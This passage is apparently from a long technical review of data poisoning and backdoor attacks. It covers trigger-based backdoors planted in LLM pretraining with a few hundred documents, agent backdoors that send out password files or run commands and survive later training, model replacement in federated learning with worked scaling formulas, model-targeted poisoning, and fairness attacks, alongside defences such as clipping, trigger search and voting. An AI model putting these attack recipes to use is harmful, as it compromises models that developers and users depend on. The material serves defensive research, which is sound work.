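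Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of a genuine document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

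The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. At the standard 20 training tokens per parameter, that is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

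General damage to a model depends on the share of poison instead. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models in which a share ε of the tokens was corrupted and measured the relative rise Δ in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The values of C and a changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and did not test any backdoors. If their law also holds for very small shares, the effect of 250 poisoned documents on a model's overall quality becomes harder to notice as the training set grows, while the backdoor works as well as before.

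### A different language, and fine-tuning

Because models easily learn to produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues also tried to make one switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

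The number of poisoned examples needed depended somewhat on how they were spread across batches. The model needed more when half of a batch was poisoned than when a tenth was, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples. In another test, Souly and colleagues trained three checkpoints of Pythia, from early, middle and late in pretraining, on batches made entirely of poisoned examples. About four batches were enough each time. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,000 examples, far more than 250, though concentrating them in so few batches probably wasted many of them. The constant number therefore depends on the backdoor and on how the poisoned examples are spread through training.

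In fine-tuning, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They used training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the attack success rate, where n is the size of the training set and k the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

The formula gives a success rate of about 80% with 30 poisoned examples among 1,000, and 76% with 30 among 100,000. Three or four more poisoned examples would make up the difference. The formula's exact form means little, because Souly and colleagues warn that others would fit about as well.

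When GPT-3.5-Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave success rates above 80% at all three training set sizes. The learning rate had more effect than the size of the training set. With a set of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

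### Later training

Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the 72-model experiment, says the result applies only to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour in its own setup. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data. In practice, developers also keep training a language model after pretraining, first on example answers and then often with preference training, which teaches it to favour one answer over another. The gibberish models had no further training, so the experiment does not show whether their backdoor would survive it.

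Souly and colleagues tested whether the language-switch backdoor would survive further training. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They then imitated safety training with German questions answered in English. A hundred of these examples reduced the success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly countered the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples so well.

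In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had earlier put models of up to 7 billion parameters through both kinds of later training. Poison made up 0.1% of the models' 100 billion pre-training tokens. The researchers tried four attacks and counted an attack as persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

- The gibberish backdoor persisted, and worked on up to 100% of prompts.
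- A backdoor that makes the model repeat its private instructions persisted too.
- A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not persist.
- A preference for one product or false fact over another persisted, but it has no trigger and so is not a backdoor.

The gibberish backdoor also persisted when poison made up only 0.001% of the data. That is still a million tokens, more than twice as many as in 250 documents.

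Hu and colleagues also put their agents through a third stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. So a backdoor with a harmful payload can survive a complete training process, at least in models of this size.

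The result depended heavily on how the poison was written. Hu and colleagues reached only 3.2% with imitation conversations, the kind of poison Zhang and colleagues had used, but 92.7% with documents such as forum answers and change logs that state in plain prose that the trigger calls for the command. They suggest that a model learns such a statement as a fact, which later training doesn't contradict, whereas clean conversations can overwrite behavior learned from poisoned ones.

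The amount of poison mattered too. With the rare string, the attack's success rate was 20.0% on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 0.1% poison, but 1.4% when the poison was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data. Those documents hold about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. So an amount of text that reliably produced gibberish when tested before any later training hardly worked for a harmful command tested after later training. The low-dose figures come from single training runs, and a run with 20 times as much poison as the 2,500 documents had a slightly lower success rate, 0.8%.

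An attacker who supplies a finished model is in a stronger position. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in models for programming tasks. When the code contained a certain comment, the model sent a file of passwords to the attacker. The researchers then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer would. The table gives the success rates on 100 test cases, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

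| Model size (parameters) | After planting | After example answers | After reinforcement learning | After both, with a strengthened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Training on example answers did nearly all the damage to the backdoor. A short calculation shows what decides how much it does. If L_bd is the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's response as the label, and L_cl the loss on the developer's clean examples, one clean training step with learning rate η gives approximately

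$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{cl}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, \langle \nabla L_{\text{bd}},\, \nabla L_{\text{cl}} \rangle$$

The backdoor survives better if its loss starts very low or if the two gradients don't point in opposite directions. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models a little longer to improve both, using their own clean examples, and got the figures in the last column. They needed to know the kind of task and the software that runs the agent, but they didn't need the developer's data.

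The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose steeply with model size, but Zhan and colleagues did not. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the poison taught models to prefer one thing over another, without a trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Perhaps clean fine-tuning weakens a general preference more easily than a reaction to a rare trigger. None of these experiments used models close in size to the largest commercial ones.

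### Searching a finished model for triggers

An owner who suspects a backdoor can try to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the owner takes some clean images x and looks for one small change δ that moves all of them into a class c:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{x} L(x + \delta,\, c;\, \theta) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert$$

The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. The owner repeats the search for every class, and if one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be the trigger. In the loan model, getting everyone in the file approved by changing incomes means adding more than 25 thousand to the lowest income, while adding the phrase changes a single field. For language models, the search has to find words instead of pixels, and some methods optimise a probability for each possible word.

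Model inspection means examining the network itself. Some researchers train a classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Others look for suspicious neurons, then remove them or work out which inputs would activate them.

Both approaches can raise false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports small patches that act as triggers in networks nobody had poisoned, including downloaded ones. In one example, the patch covered 6% of the image.

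They can also miss backdoors altogether. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, but lets anyone with a secret key get a wrong answer by slightly changing any input. For an input of d numbers, the change has a size of about d^ε for some small ε, while exploiting a network's natural weaknesses takes a change of about √d. With a million numbers and ε = 0.1, those sizes are about 4 and 1,000. The attack works even if the owner can verify that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the random numbers the algorithm uses. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples can't do this.

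### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors in general, because a trigger is a feature of the data like any other. If an attacker adds hats to photos of cats, the result looks like a pattern that a photo collection might contain anyway. Clean data also produce triggers that nobody planted. A classifier trained on ImageNet will often answer "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to a picture of something else, and deer antlers have a similar effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10. An algorithm that has only the dataset has no basis for distinguishing planted triggers from natural ones.

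Every defence relies on some assumption about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows that assumption can try to violate it.

| What the defence assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|
| The network's features separate poisoned examples from clean ones | The attacker designs poison whose features blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The attacker uses something larger but natural, such as a hat |
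| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data | Clean-label examples can help it |
| Features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Important features may occur in only a few examples |

Methods like Levine and Feizi's voting scheme make the assumption in the bottom row, which is why the scheme's guarantees cover only a few poisoned examples if accuracy is to stay high.

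Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when k other examples with that feature were in its training data. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

which is how much one more example helps. To estimate this for a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Their practical detection method uses a cheaper approximation, removes the examples that contain the strongest feature, and worked against a range of standard attacks. They defend the assumption by pointing out that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to pick out the attacker's. The price is that the method may throw out genuine examples. A few photographs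 of a rare breed of dog also teach a network a lot.

The argument applies to someone who has only the data. A bank also knows that an odd phrase has no bearing on whether a borrower repays, and it may know which broker submitted every form containing that phrase. An owner who mainly wants a reliable model may not care whether anyone planted the weakness, because an outsider can exploit the tennis ball as easily as the red square.

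With agents, the owner can also watch for the payload instead of the trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, asking a person to confirm risky ones and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. This works because downloading and running an unknown script is suspicious whatever prompted it, whereas a loan approval caused by a backdoor looks like any other approval.

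## Can an attacker replace the model with one of their own choosing?

An attacker who can change the model file can install any model they like. In federated learning, one participant can do nearly the same in a single round if the server averages updates without limiting their size. An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less control, and may need as many poisoned examples as there are clean ones to produce a particular model.

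### Swapping the model file

If a bank downloads a finished loan model and runs it unchanged, its loan decisions depend entirely on the parameters in the file. An attacker can swap that file on the publisher's server, during the download or on the bank's disk. The attacker needs no access to the training data, and no contributions from honest participants dilute the change. The attacker can also keep most of the original model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) mentions earlier attacks that inserted a backdoored component into a finished model.

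The bank can detect a swap by computing the file's hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the hash the publisher announced. If the attacker might alter the announcement too, the publisher can sign the file with a secret key. But a signature doesn't help if the attacker is the publisher, or changed the model before the publisher signed it. The bank can then judge the model only by its behaviour, and a backdoored model can pass every ordinary test. Fine-tuning would change the parameters the attacker chose, but a backdoor may survive it.

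### Replacing a shared model in one round

In federated learning, the attacker has to get past the averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their way of doing this model replacement. Let G be the current shared model and n the number of participants. In each round, the server picks m of them, sends them G, and receives a retrained model Lᵢ from each. It then computes

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (L_i - G)$$

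where η is the server's learning rate. Suppose participant m is the attacker and wants the new model to be X. Setting the left side equal to X and solving for the attacker's submission gives

$$L_m = G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} (L_i - G)$$

The attacker doesn't know the last sum, but as training converges the honest changes become small and largely cancel out. Leaving them out gives

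$$L_m \approx G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G)$$

With n = 100, η = 1 and a one-parameter model currently at 0.50, an attacker who wants 0.80 submits 0.50 + 100 × 0.30 = 30.5. The server then computes 0.50 + (30.5 − 0.50)/100 = 0.80. If nine honest participants each raise the parameter by 0.02 in the same round, the result is 0.8018. The same arithmetic lets one participant control any fixed weighted sum, except that the attacker here ignores the other updates instead of subtracting them.

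The attacker may not know n or η. A factor that is too small moves the model only part of the way. For example, a factor of 50 would give 0.65. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the factor in each round and testing the new shared model for the backdoor. In their experiments, factors well below n/η worked, and factors above it did not ruin the model.

To make X, the attacker starts from G and trains on batches that mix ordinary and backdoor examples, at a lower learning rate than the honest participants. This keeps X close to G, which preserves X's accuracy and avoids making the submission larger than necessary.

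### What one participant achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. In the second, about 83,000 simulated participants, each based on a Reddit user's posts, trained a model that suggests the next word. The attacker wanted it to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

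One malicious submission in one round immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% and left accuracy on the main task unchanged. When the attacker poisoned only the participant's data and sent the resulting model without scaling it up, the shared model did not learn the backdoor. A single submission could also introduce ten backdoor sentences, each of which worked at least 90% of the time.

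An attacker with more participants gets picked more often. On CIFAR-10, controlling 1% of the participants was as effective as poisoning the data of 20%. On the Reddit task, eight participants were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write in their introduction that matching this with data poisoning would take 400 participants, but in their results they report 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000. By either figure, model replacement needed at least 50 times fewer participants.

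Honest training gradually erased the backdoors. Those planted in the first rounds disappeared quickly, because honest updates at that stage are large and point the same way. Backdoors planted near convergence lasted much longer, and even one that Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider poor worked for more than 20 rounds.

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, scaled up only the part of the update that served the attack, not the part from ordinary training. In their main example, one of ten participants tried to make a clothing classifier label a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. After three rounds, the shared model labeled it a sneaker with high confidence, and training still converged to good accuracy on other pictures. This was a targeted attack rather than a backdoor because nobody altered the picture.

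A server that tested each update separately could have caught the attacker, because the malicious update on its own produced a model with low accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore had the attacker alternate between training for the attack and training for ordinary accuracy, while keeping the update close to a normal one. This version would have passed the server's checks in almost every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the method requires the attacker to take part in every round and does not converge on large networks.

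Both groups also got past Krum, the rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours. Krum makes replacement easier in one respect, because it doesn't average updates and so the attacker can submit X without scaling it up. Near convergence, Krum is likely to pick a model close to G. In a test with 1,000 participants, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them had a high probability of having their model picked. Taking the median of the updates would protect the shared model better, but it lowered the Reddit model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% when there was no attack.

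### Limiting the size of updates

A submission of 30.5 stands out when the honest ones lie near 0.5, and the server can limit its effect without deciding whether it is malicious. Norm clipping shrinks every update Δ that is longer than a bound M to length M and leaves shorter ones alone:

$$\Delta_{\text{clipped}} = \frac{\Delta}{\max\big(1,\; \lVert \Delta \rVert / M\big)}$$

In the one-parameter example, the attacker's update is 30. With M = 0.1, the server shrinks it to 0.1, which moves the shared model from 0.50 to 0.501. The attacker would need about 300 such updates to reach 0.80, and honest participants would keep pulling the parameter back.

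*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the bound M and trained X so that the length of the scaled-up update did not exceed it.

In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected accuracy on other digits, but a maximum of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to the clipped updates made the maximum of 5 work much better. The attack was also weaker when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of the participants, or tried to change how the model read 7s from more writers.

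These conditions somewhat favoured the server, because honest participants also held correctly labelled 7s from the writers under attack, and their updates helped repair the damage. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature. When they tested clipping and noise with 1,000 Reddit users per round, the backdoor still worked for some sentences if the attacker controlled 50 of those users. Bounds tight enough to stop the backdoor also made the model noticeably worse at its main task.

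Results also differ between tasks. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) compares privacy methods as defences. It reports that a clipping bound of 10 cut a backdoor's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, but left three backdoors in a Reddit model at 60 to 70%. Clipping limits how far one participant can move the model, so it works best against backdoors that need a large change. *FTA* (2023) describes an attack whose trigger adapts to the input. The attack needs much smaller updates, and clipping affected it less than it affected the earlier attacks in that paper's comparison.

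Clipping is harder to apply if the server can't see individual updates. A single update can reveal private data, so many federated systems are designed to use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server then couldn't tell which participant had sent 30.5. Participants could prove that their updates are short enough without revealing them, but Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that doing this efficiently was still an open research problem.

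### Attacks and defences since 2025

Researchers now usually test new attacks against clipping. *DOPA* (2025), for instance, tests a backdoor attack from a single participant against clipping bounds of 1.0 and 0.1. It also tests the attack against a server that trains a new model to imitate the answers of the participants' models on public data, instead of averaging those models. Scaling up an update has no direct effect on such a server.

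*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement highly effective but less realistic than an attack in which several participants send modest backdoored updates over many rounds. Replacement works best when the model is near convergence, and a participant usually can't choose when the server picks it. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that deployed models often keep training after they converge, so a patient attacker gets many chances.

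A server can also try to filter out malicious updates before it averages. Attackers make this difficult by adding a penalty to their own training for looking unusual, which trades some of the attack's strength for a better chance of being accepted. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, respond with a filter that adapts in each round. It raises every component of an update to a power φ, which makes differences between updates easier to see:

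$$\varphi = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\, e^{-kD}$$

D measures how widely the updates spread in that round, and k sets how quickly φ falls as D grows. φ is close to its maximum when the updates look alike, because a stealthy attack may be hidden among them, and close to 1 when they are widely spread, so that the filter doesn't discard honest participants with unusual data. The server then finds a core group of similar updates and discards those that differ too much from it. This assumes that most participants in the round are honest. Hu and colleagues report lower attack success and higher ordinary accuracy than earlier defences.

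*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the effect of a successful replacement. The server divides the participants into groups, each group trains its own model, and the models vote on the answer. As in Levine and Feizi's voting scheme, an attacker who completely takes over one model controls only one vote. The attacker cannot change the winning answer if its lead is large enough.

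The guarantee is weak if the models make too many mistakes even without an attack. When some participants hold only pictures of cats and dogs and others only ships and planes, random grouping can produce a model trained on very few examples of some classes. Nakada and colleagues have every participant train briefly, infer from the updates which participants hold similar data, and then spread those participants across the groups. The vote could then tolerate nearly twice as many malicious participants as with random grouping. But both this grouping and the filter in *FAROS* require the server to see each participant's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

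### Steering training towards a target model

An attacker who can only supply data has to get honest training to produce the target model. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that does this by adding one example at a time. Let θ_p be the target model. The attacker knows the clean data and the training procedure, and proceeds as follows.

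1. The attacker trains a model θ_t on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. The attacker looks for the example that θ_t fits worst compared with the target, which is the one with the largest difference l(θ_t; x, y) − l(θ_p; x, y).
3. The attacker adds that example to the poison.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until no example separates the two models by more than a set amount.

Suppose the target model refuses every self-employed applicant and the current model approves them. The attacker would add a self-employed borrower who defaulted to the training data, because the target predicts that outcome and the current model doesn't. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, Suya and colleagues prove that the largest difference in loss between the two models shrinks towards zero, roughly as log T / T after T poisoned examples. It shrinks faster if the target also fits the clean data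 fairly well.

They also prove that the attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned examples have to offset the target model's higher loss on the clean data. Suppose the target's total loss on the clean data is 600 higher than another model's, and its loss on any single example can be at most 2 lower than that model's. Leaving regularisation aside, the attacker then needs at least 300 poisoned examples.

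The table shows results for support vector machines. In the first row, the attacker wanted the model to classify a group of people with low incomes as having high incomes. In the other rows, the attacker wanted a model with a certain error rate.

| Data and target | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Proven minimum | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, one group wrong | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 100% to 0.5% (in the group) |
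| Digits 1 and 7, 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 | 98.9% to 94.6% |
| Digits 1 and 7, 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 | 98.9% to 85.9% |
| Dogs and fish, 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 | 98.5% to 71.7% |

The poisoning ratios range from 9% to 48%. For the census group, the attack used close to the proven minimum, so no other choice of poison could have done much better. For the dogs and fish, and for the digits with 5% error, the minimum is only about half of what the attack used, so a more efficient attack may exist. On logistic regression, the attack did much better than Koh and colleagues' earlier method, which steered training towards decoy parameters. With the same number of poisoned examples, it lowered accuracy on one census group to 0.5%, while the earlier method left it at 95.8%. The proofs do not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

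### The reachability threshold

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a condition that an attacker can check without training anything. Training can settle at parameters w only if the gradients there cancel out. If g is the average gradient of the clean data at w, g_P the average gradient of the poison and ε the poisoning ratio, this means

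$$g + \varepsilon\, g_P = 0$$

If a single poisoned example can have a gradient of any size, a tiny ε is enough. In least-squares regression with unlimited inputs, for example, one forged point can outweigh a million genuine ones. Limits on the inputs also limit the gradients, which is why the attacker in the earlier regression example needed three forged points for every clean one. At the slope the attacker wanted, each clean point has a gradient of −1.5, while a forged point with x and y between −1 and 1 can contribute at most 0.5 in the opposite direction.

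For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, there is a limit even if the features can take any value. Code the label y as 1 or −1 and write t = y(w·x), which is positive when w classifies the example correctly and grows with its confidence. Taking the product of each example's gradient with w gives

$$w \cdot \nabla l = \frac{-t}{1 + e^{t}} \;\ge\; -0.28$$

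The lowest value occurs at t ≈ 1.28. An example that w fits more confidently than this has almost no gradient left, and one that it fits less confidently has a smaller t. If w·g is positive for the clean data, each unit of poison can cancel at most 0.28 of it, so

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{w \cdot g}{0.28}$$

If w·g = 0.14, for example, the poison has to be about half the size of the clean data. If w·g is negative and the features are unbounded, any amount of poison is enough, because an example that is badly misclassified under w can have a very large gradient.

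The threshold depends on how confident the target model is as well as on what it predicts. Suppose every clean example has x = 1 and y = 1. Targets of w = −1 and w = −0.1 both get every example wrong, but w = −0.1 is less confident. For w = −1, w·g is 0.73, and the attacker needs 2.6 times as much poison as clean data. For w = −0.1, w·g is only 0.05, and 19 forged examples per 100 clean ones are enough, but they would have to lie near x = 12.8. If the training program rejected x values above 1, the attacker would need 111 per 100 clean ones.

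### Closing the gap with Gradient Canceling

Lu and colleagues asked why poisoning harms neural networks much less than changing their parameters directly. To change the parameters directly, they used an existing method that follows the gradient to a harmful set of parameters within a given distance of the original. When this method moved the parameters of a small convolutional network for MNIST digits by up to half the length of its parameter vector, accuracy fell by 25 points. Their own 2022 attack, which poisoned 3% of the data, had moved the parameters of the same kind of network even further but lowered accuracy by only about one point. The damage therefore depends on direction as well as distance, and poisoning had moved the parameters in a much less harmful direction.

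Gradient Canceling uses the harmful parameters as a target. The attacker computes the clean data's gradient g at the target w, starts with copies of random training images, and changes their pixels to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert g + \varepsilon\, g_P \rVert^{2}$$

The attacker leaves the labels unchanged. Because w stays fixed, the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model at each step. Gradient matching, by contrast, only aligns the direction of two gradients, so it doesn't ensure that training will stop at particular parameters. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses when a victim trains it from scratch on the clean and poisoned data.

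| Data and victim | Direct change | 3% poison | 100% poison | Threshold τ | Poison at τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 115% | 69.7 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.0 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 248% | 19.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.8 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 98% | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 129% | 20.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 108% | 22.8 |

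At the threshold, poisoning did 92 to 98% as much damage as the direct change, but this required about as much poisoned data as clean data, or more. With 3% poison, it did 30 to 63% as much damage. Their 2022 attack, also with 3% poison, had lowered the accuracy of the same models by only one to six points, so much of the earlier gap came from weak attacks rather than a limit on poisoning.

Some of the damage depended on poisoned images with pixels outside the normal range of brightness. When Lu and colleagues kept the poisoned MNIST pixels within that range, the accuracy losses at 3% poison fell to 11.3, 3.3 and 5.9 points. A filter that removes examples with unusual gradients reduced them further, to 9.7, 2.3 and 4.4. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data also weakened the attack, but this defence can lower accuracy more than the attack does. With 0.8% poison, the convolutional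 network lost 2.8 points without a defence, while dividing the data among 1,200 models lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points before any attack.

The thresholds in the table are estimates for these victims. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the constant for two classes because it predicted the results better. The minimum they can prove for ten classes is about four times lower, and for neural networks, reaching even that minimum is only a necessary condition. The direct changes are not a worst case either. When the limit was a tenth of the parameters' length, the convolutional network lost 27 points from random changes but only 0.4 from changes that followed the gradient.

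### Is a particular model ever the goal?

Attackers arguably choose a model's parameters only as a means to another goal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced a model to plant a backdoor, Bhagoji and colleagues scaled up an update to get one sandal misclassified, and Lu and colleagues chose their targets to lower accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) uses replacement to install a model that is less resistant to misleading inputs. Suya and colleagues point out that a target model can represent any objective, so their method is a general tool.

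The experiments mostly support the objection. After a successful replacement, the next honest updates move the shared model away from X, but the attacker is satisfied as long as the backdoor works. Poison can also cause most of the intended accuracy loss without reaching the target model. For logistic regression on MNIST, 10% poison lowered accuracy by 64 points, compared with 71 for changing the parameters directly, although the threshold for reaching the target was 115%. Halving all of the target's parameters left its predictions unchanged, and with 3% poison, aiming for the halved target raised the accuracy loss from 23 points to 44. The halved target was therefore better for an attacker who wanted errors, though one who wanted the exact original parameters would have considered it a failure.

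Studying a target model separately from the attacker's goal is still useful. An attacker who can make training produce a particular model gets all of its behaviour, whether the model is inaccurate, backdoored or unfair. But a proof that poisoning can't produce one harmful model doesn't show that it can't produce another that does the same harm, so a bank that wants to rule out a kind of behaviour would have to rule out every model that shows it.

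## How can a model be made unfair without losing accuracy?

An attacker can keep a model's total number of mistakes the same but change which mistakes it makes, so that one group gets more wrong approvals and another gets more wrong refusals. Some published attacks come close to this, but the one with the largest effect on fairness also reduced accuracy a lot.

### Two measures of unfairness

Let S be an applicant's group, A or B. Let Y be 1 if the applicant is qualified, meaning they would repay, and let Ŷ be 1 if the model approves them. The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between the groups' approval rates:

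$$\text{SPD} = \big|\, P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = A) - P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = B) \,\big|$$

The equalized odds difference (EOD) compares only people with the same true outcome. The true-positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model approves, and the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it approves. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, use the larger of the two gaps:

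$$\text{EOD} = \max_{y \in \{0, 1\}} \big|\, P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y, S = A) - P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y, S = B) \,\big|$$

Other researchers average the two gaps or use only the gap in true-positive rates, the equal opportunity difference.

Suppose each group has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants, and the loan model treats both groups alike until someone poisons its training data.

| | Each group before | Group A after | Group B after |
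|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and approved | 450 | 490 | 410 |
| Qualified but refused | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Unqualified but approved | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Unqualified and refused | 450 | 410 | 490 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 98% | 82% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 18% | 2% |

Both measures rise from 0 to 16 percentage points, but the model still makes 100 mistakes in each group. Even a bank that checks accuracy separately for each group would see 90% for both, before and after the change.

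The two measures can give conflicting results. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B were qualified, a model that made no mistakes would have an SPD of 20 points and an EOD of 0.

### How much unfairness a given accuracy allows

A group's approval rate is its share of qualified applicants, plus the share the model wrongly approves, minus the share it wrongly refuses. If b is the share of qualified applicants in a group and e is the model's error rate there, then

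$$\text{SPD} \le |b_A - b_B| + e_A + e_B$$

In the loan example, the gap in approval rates can be at most 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 points. It reaches 20 when all 100 mistakes in group A are wrong approvals and all 100 in group B are wrong refusals. If the model were 99% accurate in both groups, the gap could be at most 2 points. An attacker who wants a large gap must therefore start with a fairly inaccurate model or with groups that already differ, or else give up some accuracy.

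An attacker can get around this limit by targeting a group that has few qualified members or one that is small. If only one in ten members of group B were qualified, the model could refuse the whole group and still be right about 90% of its members, although its true-positive rate there would be zero. Now suppose group A has 1,900 applicants and group B has 100, with half of each group qualified. If the model refuses everyone in group B, its accuracy over all 2,000 applicants falls only from 90% to 88%, while the gap in approval rates rises to 50 points. This is close to a subpopulation attack. A bank that checked accuracy in group B alone would find that it had fallen to 50%.

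### Attacks that use gradients

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) begins with disparate impact, the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the advantaged group's. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, this ratio should be at least 0.8. In the loan example, it falls from 1 to 42/58, or about 0.72.

The ratio is hard to attack directly because it jumps whenever a decision changes, so Solans and colleagues use a smoother objective. With group B as the disadvantaged group, the attacker chooses poison P to achieve

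$$\max_{P} \; \sum_{i \in B} \ell\big(x_i, \text{approve};\, \theta^{*}(P)\big) + \lambda \sum_{j \in A} \ell\big(x_j, \text{refuse};\, \theta^{*}(P)\big)$$

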